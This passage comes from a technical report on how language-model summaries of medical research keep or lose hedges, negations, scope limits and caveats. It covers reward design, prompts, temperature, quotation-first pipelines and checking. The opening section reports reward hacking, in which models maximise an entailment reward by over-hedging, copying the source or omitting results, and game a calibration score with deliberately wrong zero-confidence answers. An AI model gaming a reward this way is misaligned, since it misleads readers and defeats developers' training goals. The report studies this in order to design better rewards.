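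The model also learns whatever earns the reward, including things the developer did not intend. Suppose the reward is the share of statements that the source supports. Each of these outputs would earn the maximum of 1.0:

| Output | Why every statement counts as supported | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Drug A may have lowered systolic pressure. It may not have reduced strokes." | If something did not happen, it follows logically that it may not have happened. | The second sentence adds a doubt that the report does not express. |
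| The whole report, word for word | The source entails itself. | It is not a summary. |
| "The trial included 212 adults." | The report gives this number. | It leaves out every result. |

The first row shows a general problem with using entailment as a reward. A weaker claim is always at least as easy to support as a stronger one, so a model can never lose points by adding "may". The reward would correct certainty inflation by encouraging the model to hedge too much.

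Rewards for calibrated confidence have a similar loophole. A model rewarded only by the Brier score can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited poorly designed rewards on reasoning tasks. Their loss of accuracy, compared with models trained only for accuracy, was largest on the harder questions. Some of the other rewards it tested pushed models towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence.

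Experiments have already shown models leaving details out of summaries. Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries had higher faithfulness scores, so they ranked models by the average of faithfulness and completeness. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare summaries from before and after they trained their models, it chose the earlier ones in seven of eight comparisons, often because they contained more detail. The trained models had dropped details that carried a risk of error. A model could drop caveats in the same way without lowering its score.

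A reward for keeping qualifiers would therefore need several parts, for example:

reward = F + aC − b|δ| − cL.

F is the share of supported statements, C is the share of the source's important qualifiers that the summary keeps, δ is the change in certainty, and L is the summary's length as a fraction of the source's. The developer chooses the weights a, b and c. Because the formula ignores the sign of δ, adding an unnecessary "may" lowers the reward as much as dropping a needed one. C penalizes dropping a caveat, and L penalizes copying the whole source. This reward is untested, and it can be no better than the tools that measure its parts. For example, if a certainty classifier misses increases, the model could change "suggests" to "proves" without penalty.

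The checker that supplies the training reward should not also grade the trained model. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o both marked the training errors and gave one of the main scores. Ye and colleagues trained with two metrics and tested with others, which is safer. *MaxIM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to update a summary as new text arrives. Its judge compares summaries separately for truthfulness and for how much useful information they retain. A test for qualifiers would also need to check whether the summary keeps each important limit in the source.

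## Prompts, settings and system designs that keep qualifiers

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change its instructions, the steps before and after it writes, and sometimes its settings. The two main studies seem to contradict each other on instructions and settings.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | From 2023 to early 2025 | Mostly newer, and mostly small |
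| Task | Summarize an abstract | Rewrite one sentence |
| Error counted | A broader claim, including a change to the present tense | Any change in certainty |
| Effect of added instructions | Odds of a generalized conclusion rose by a factor of 1.90 | Distortion in news rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9% |
| Effect of temperature 0 | 76% lower odds than at 0.7 | 9% to 20% more distortion than at 1 |

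### Asking for accuracy

In their accuracy prompt, Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts each model summarized with a generalized conclusion.

| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
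| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

DeepSeek accounts for more than half of the net increase. Without DeepSeek, the share of generalized summaries rises only from 54% to 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

Belem and colleagues added three instructions in turn: to preserve the meaning of the original text, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three, the share of paraphrases that changed the source's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The ratio of paraphrases that inflated certainty to those that deflated it stayed at 1.4 with the first two instructions and reached 1.0 only when the third was added. The researchers did not test the third instruction alone. At a ratio of 1.0, inflation and deflation were equally common, but about 40% of paraphrases still had one or the other.

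The two studies may disagree because they count different errors. ChatGPT-3.5's present-tense sentence about coffee, described earlier, counted as an overgeneralization, but it began "The results suggest", which makes it sound less certain than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broad claims contained such hedges. An accuracy prompt that encouraged hedged broad claims would increase the number of overgeneralizations they counted without making the summaries overstate certainty.

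Length is another possible cause. A summary counts as generalized if it contains even one broad claim, so if the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries, they had more chances to include one. Belem and colleagues' rewrites were single sentences, which had no room for additional claims.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a third explanation, which they did not test: mentioning inaccuracies makes them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Belem and colleagues used a similar prohibition, "Do not hallucinate", and it did not backfire, although it followed a positive instruction. The studies also used different models, and Liao and colleagues found that asking recent GPT models for scientific accuracy led them to add qualifications. To separate these explanations, a study would have to give the same models the same abstracts with each set of instructions,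 then measure both scope and certainty.

Until then, it seems sensible to specify what the summary should preserve instead of asking for accuracy in general. An instruction can also direct the model to a particular weakness in the source. In Yun and colleagues' experiments with cancer trials, models were less influenced by spin when they looked for it before rating a treatment.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. If the model gives each possible next token a score zᵢ, the probability of choosing token i at temperature T is

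pᵢ = e^(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ ÷ T).

A low temperature favours the tokens with the highest scores. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the top one, which is called greedy decoding.

Peters and Chin-Yee found a very large effect of temperature. At face value, a model that generalized in 50% of its summaries at temperature 0.7 would do so in about 19% at temperature 0, roughly the rate in the medical abstracts themselves. The paper's tables of counts leave out the 400 summaries written at temperature 0, so they don't show which models account for the effect. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, greedy decoding mostly increased inflation, and Llama 3.3 had the largest increase.

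Both results could be right. If the most probable wording for the drug A trial is "Drug A lowered systolic pressure", greedy decoding would keep the past tense, which improves Peters and Chin-Yee's score, and drop "may have", which worsens Belem and colleagues' score. The results could also differ because of the models or the higher temperatures each study used for comparison.

Research on newer models suggests, but doesn't establish, that adjusting the temperature is not a complete remedy. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries remained more faithful at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, and with more and less specific prompts. Many chat interfaces also don't let users change the temperature.

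### Quotations before summaries

A model that summarizes a paper in one call has to select, shorten and reword at the same time. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) separates these tasks. For each document, a language model lists individual claims and copies the exact words that support each one. A program then searches the document for the copied words and discards the claim if it finds no close match. Later steps merge claims that several documents share, select the important ones, and write sentences with codes that identify the source.

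For drug A, one record might contain:

- **Claim:** Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg.
- **Quotation:** "drug A may have lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks"

The claim has lost its hedge, but the quotation still has it, so an automatic check or a careful reader can find the error.

Guan tested the system on English news. Human annotators judged 89% of its claims fully supported, compared with 68% for a model that wrote its summary and citations in one call. Checking a claim took them 9 seconds instead of 31. The system costs about eight times as much as a single call and adds 65 seconds per summary, so a reader who checks three claims roughly recovers the time:

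65 ÷ (31 − 9) ≈ 3.

The design guarantees that every sentence links to a real passage, but not that the passage supports the sentence. It could also lose qualifiers. The step that writes the summary receives the claims without the quotations, so it cannot restore a missing "may". The selection step favours claims that appear in several documents, while a trial's exclusions often appear only in its own report. A developer could pass the quotations to the writing step and exempt caveats from the ranking. Guan measured faithfulness and citation quality, but not hedges or caveats separately.

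*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model plan each output sentence as a small program that specifies which source sentences to copy, paraphrase, compress or merge. Separate calls then carry out these operations. With GPT-4o, a score for document-level citations in news summaries rose from 63.8 to 94.4 out of 100, but on one set of questions the rate of exactly correct answers fell from 44.0% to 41.0%.

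A reviewer could see from such a plan that it never uses the kidney sentence, or could require the plan to merge every result with its exclusions. Compressing a sentence may remove hedges that copying it would preserve. Wan and colleagues did not test either effect.

### Required fields

Quotations preserve wording, but the system may quote the wrong sentences. A form with required fields tells it what to look for.

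| Field | Entry for drug A |
|---|---|
| Main result | Systolic pressure lower by 4 mmHg |
| Population and period | 212 adults with mild hypertension, 12 weeks |
| Certainty | "May have" |
| Outcomes without a benefit | Strokes |
| Exclusions and limitations | Patients with kidney disease excluded |
| Harms | Not stated |

The form needs a "not stated" option, because a model that has to fill every field might invent a side effect. A missing entry also gives an LLM judge something definite to check.

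The evidence for such forms is mostly indirect. A heading for constraints in a compaction prompt helped agents keep instructions during tool use and research but not in long chats. In *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026), a small Llama model filled in a form for each retrieved passage, including the passage's claim and the evidence for possible answers. On 100 passages, 98.2% of the forms were valid, and claim extraction matched human annotations 91.4% of the time. If the system cannot repair an invalid form, it treats the passage as uninformative, not as support. The form had no fields for populations, limitations or harms, so the test does not show how well a model would fill those in.

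### Checking sentences after writing

Guan's system checks every finished sentence against the passages it cites. An entailment model tests the whole sentence and then each fact in it, which can catch one unsupported clause in an otherwise correct sentence. If a sentence fails, the system looks for a better passage or rewrites it, and deletes the sentence if it still fails. Without this step, an automatic faithfulness score fell from 0.91 to 0.86.

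Deleting sentences that fail a faithfulness check could remove qualifiers, because stress tests of faithfulness metrics showed that some checkers give correct negations low scores. If a checker rejected "It did not reduce strokes" and the system deleted the sentence, the reader would lose the finding. Replacing a failed sentence with the relevant quotation from the source would be safer.

A sentence check also cannot detect the missing kidney exclusion, so the system needs to compare the summary with the completed form too. To preserve the source's level of certainty, Belem and colleagues propose, but did not test, writing several versions and rejecting those that a checker finds more or less certain than the source.

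### Checking during writing

Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, check a summary while the model is still writing it. For each likely next token, a small entailment model estimates the probability p that the source supports the text so far. If p is below 0.5, the system changes the token's score from z to

z + λ log( p ÷ (1 − p) ),

where λ controls the strength of the penalty. With p = 0.1 and λ = 1, the token becomes nine times less likely relative to tokens without a penalty.

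With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average share of supported sentences rose from 81.5% to 87.0% on one set of news articles and from 87.9% to 90.8% on another. Writing took about 1.4 times as long with this model and up to 2.9 times as long with a 1-billion-parameter model. The method needs access to the model's token scores, so it doesn't work with commercial services that hide them.

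Harary and colleagues tested only factual consistency, and their definition of it suggests that hedges would benefit less. A partial sentence counts as supported if some sensible ending would make the complete text faithful. "Drug A lowered systolic pressure" could still end with "according to preliminary evidence", so it should receive no penalty until the sentence ends. The method may protect negations better, because "not" usually comes before the verb and few natural endings could make "Drug A reduced strokes" faithful to a source that says it did not. The method cannot penalize the model for leaving out a caveat, since the text remains supported without it.

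### Showing disagreement

Even a perfect summary of one trial can mislead if another trial found the opposite. Suppose the search returns both invented stroke trials, one in which drug A reduced strokes and one in which it did not. A model that combines them into a single answer may report only one result.

Guan's system uses an entailment model to find contradictory claims, then states both with their sources. On 245 news stories, it reported 61% of the conflicts that annotators had marked, compared with 18% for a single call.

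Hossain and colleagues calculate how much the sources disagree. For each passage, the small Llama model gives a number of points eⱼ to each of M possible answers. The passage's support for answer j and its remaining ignorance are

bⱼ = eⱼ ÷ (Σe + M),

u = M ÷ (Σe + M).

The conflict K between two passages is the sum of the products of their support for different answers. Their combined uncertainty is

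U = u₁u₂ + wK,

where w is 0.6 by default. If each stroke trial gives 8 points to its own answer and none to the other, then each has b = 0.8 and u = 0.2. K is 0.64 and U is about 0.42. The system answers directly below 0.35 and declines to answer from 0.65 upwards, so here it would explain that the trials disagree. If both trials had supported the same answer, K would be 0 and U only 0.04.

On questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence, the system recognized and explained the disagreement in 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 12.1% for ordinary RAG. The share of answers with unsupported statements fell from 68.4% to 34.8%. Each query took about 1.7 times as long.

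Both systems look for contradictory answers, but medical findings often differ in scope without contradicting each other. For example, a trial that found fewer strokes after five years does not contradict one that found no reduction after 12 weeks. A side-by-side display should therefore give the population and duration next to each result. Hossain and colleagues tested only factual questions, and they treat all passages as equally reliable, so a large trial and a carelessly written website could count the same.

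### Drug A through a complete pipeline

The designs protect different qualifiers, so a developer might combine them. The following pipeline is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What the system does | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Index | Labels each chunk with the drug and section, and links results to exclusions | Caveat |
| 2. Search | Retrieves the linked passages and looks separately for contrary findings | Caveat and negation |
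| 3. Quote | Copies the relevant sentences word for word | Hedge and negation |
| 4. Fill in the form | Records the population, period, certainty, exclusions and harms | Scope restriction and caveat |
| 5. Write | Gives the model both the quotations and the form | All four, but imperfectly |
| 6. Check sentences | Compares each sentence with its quotation for support and certainty | Hedge and negation |
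| 7. Check the form | Looks for every important entry in the summary | Scope restriction and caveat |

Suppose the model writes in step 5, "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks. It did not reduce strokes." In step 6, the system finds that "may have" is missing from the first sentence and restores it. The second sentence passes. In step 7, the system finds that the summary omits the adults with mild hypertension and the kidney exclusion, and prompts the model to add both.

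The result is "Drug A may have lowered systolic pressure by 4 mmHg over 12 weeks in 212 adults with mild hypertension. It did not reduce strokes. The trial excluded patients with kidney disease."

If step 2 fails to retrieve the kidney sentence, the later checks have nothing to compare with the summary. The form would then have "not stated" under exclusions, which is unusual enough for a clinical trial to justify a second search.

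The hospital could run steps 1, 3 and 4 once for each report and store the results. Only the search, writing and final checks would need to run for every question.

### Length and readability

The full drug A report has 30 words, while "Drug A lowered systolic pressure" has five. The hedge "may have" adds two words, and "did not reduce" is two words longer than "reduced". The scope restrictions add nine words and the kidney caveat six. A tight word limit is therefore a poor reason to drop a hedge or negation, but it can force a choice between scope restrictions, caveats and other content.

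Human writers seem able to keep more detail without writing more. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, and readers rated them more informative and faithful. The human summaries also had more modifiers per noun, such as "mild" in "mild hypertension". Not every modifier is a qualifier, but modifiers can preserve a scope restriction in few words. Readers found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent, so a summary can be more coherent but less informative.

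*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) studied the trade-off more directly, using GPT-4o-mini to simplify summaries of computer science papers for readers from other scientific and technical fields. The readers preferred the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and for simplicity in 70. They did not take a comprehension test, and a reader who prefers the simpler text may not know that it has lost a qualifier.

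Computer scientists then edited 47 of the simplified summaries, with instructions to preserve the strength and scope of the claims. The edited versions scored at a US school grade level of 13.0 on a standard readability formula, compared with 12.1 for the model's versions. This does not show that the qualifiers made the summaries harder to read, because the editors also kept technical terms such as "computational lexicon" and the formula uses only word and sentence length. Im and Färber did not ask the original readers to rate the edited versions. In earlier experiments by Bott and colleagues, readers found news reports with caveats just as interesting and easy to understand as those without, which suggests that keeping qualifiers may have little downside.

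### When every sentence has a hedge

Telling the model to add "may" to every claim, in order to avoid certainty inflation, would hide which claims the source hedged. For drug A, the summary would read: "Drug A may have lowered systolic pressure. It may not have reduced strokes. The trial may have excluded patients with kidney disease." Only the first "may" comes from the report, which treats the blood pressure result as tentative but states the exclusion as fact. Belem and colleagues warn that lowering certainty can obscure well-supported conclusions.

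A general warning at the end, such as "These results may not apply to everyone", is similarly weak because it is true of almost any trial and gives the doctor no specific reason to consider kidney disease.

More caution can make a system less reliable. When Hossain and colleagues lowered the thresholds at which their system expresses doubt or declines to answer, abstentions on the ambiguous questions rose from 39.2% to 48.5%, but the share of answers with unsupported statements also rose, from 34.8% to 38.2%. At the default thresholds, only 72.5% of the system's refusals and non-definitive answers were appropriate.

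A useful qualifier makes clear which claim is in doubt and why. If a caveat would change the reader's decision, it belongs beside the claim it limits, even in a short summary. Minor limitations can go behind a link to the quoted source.
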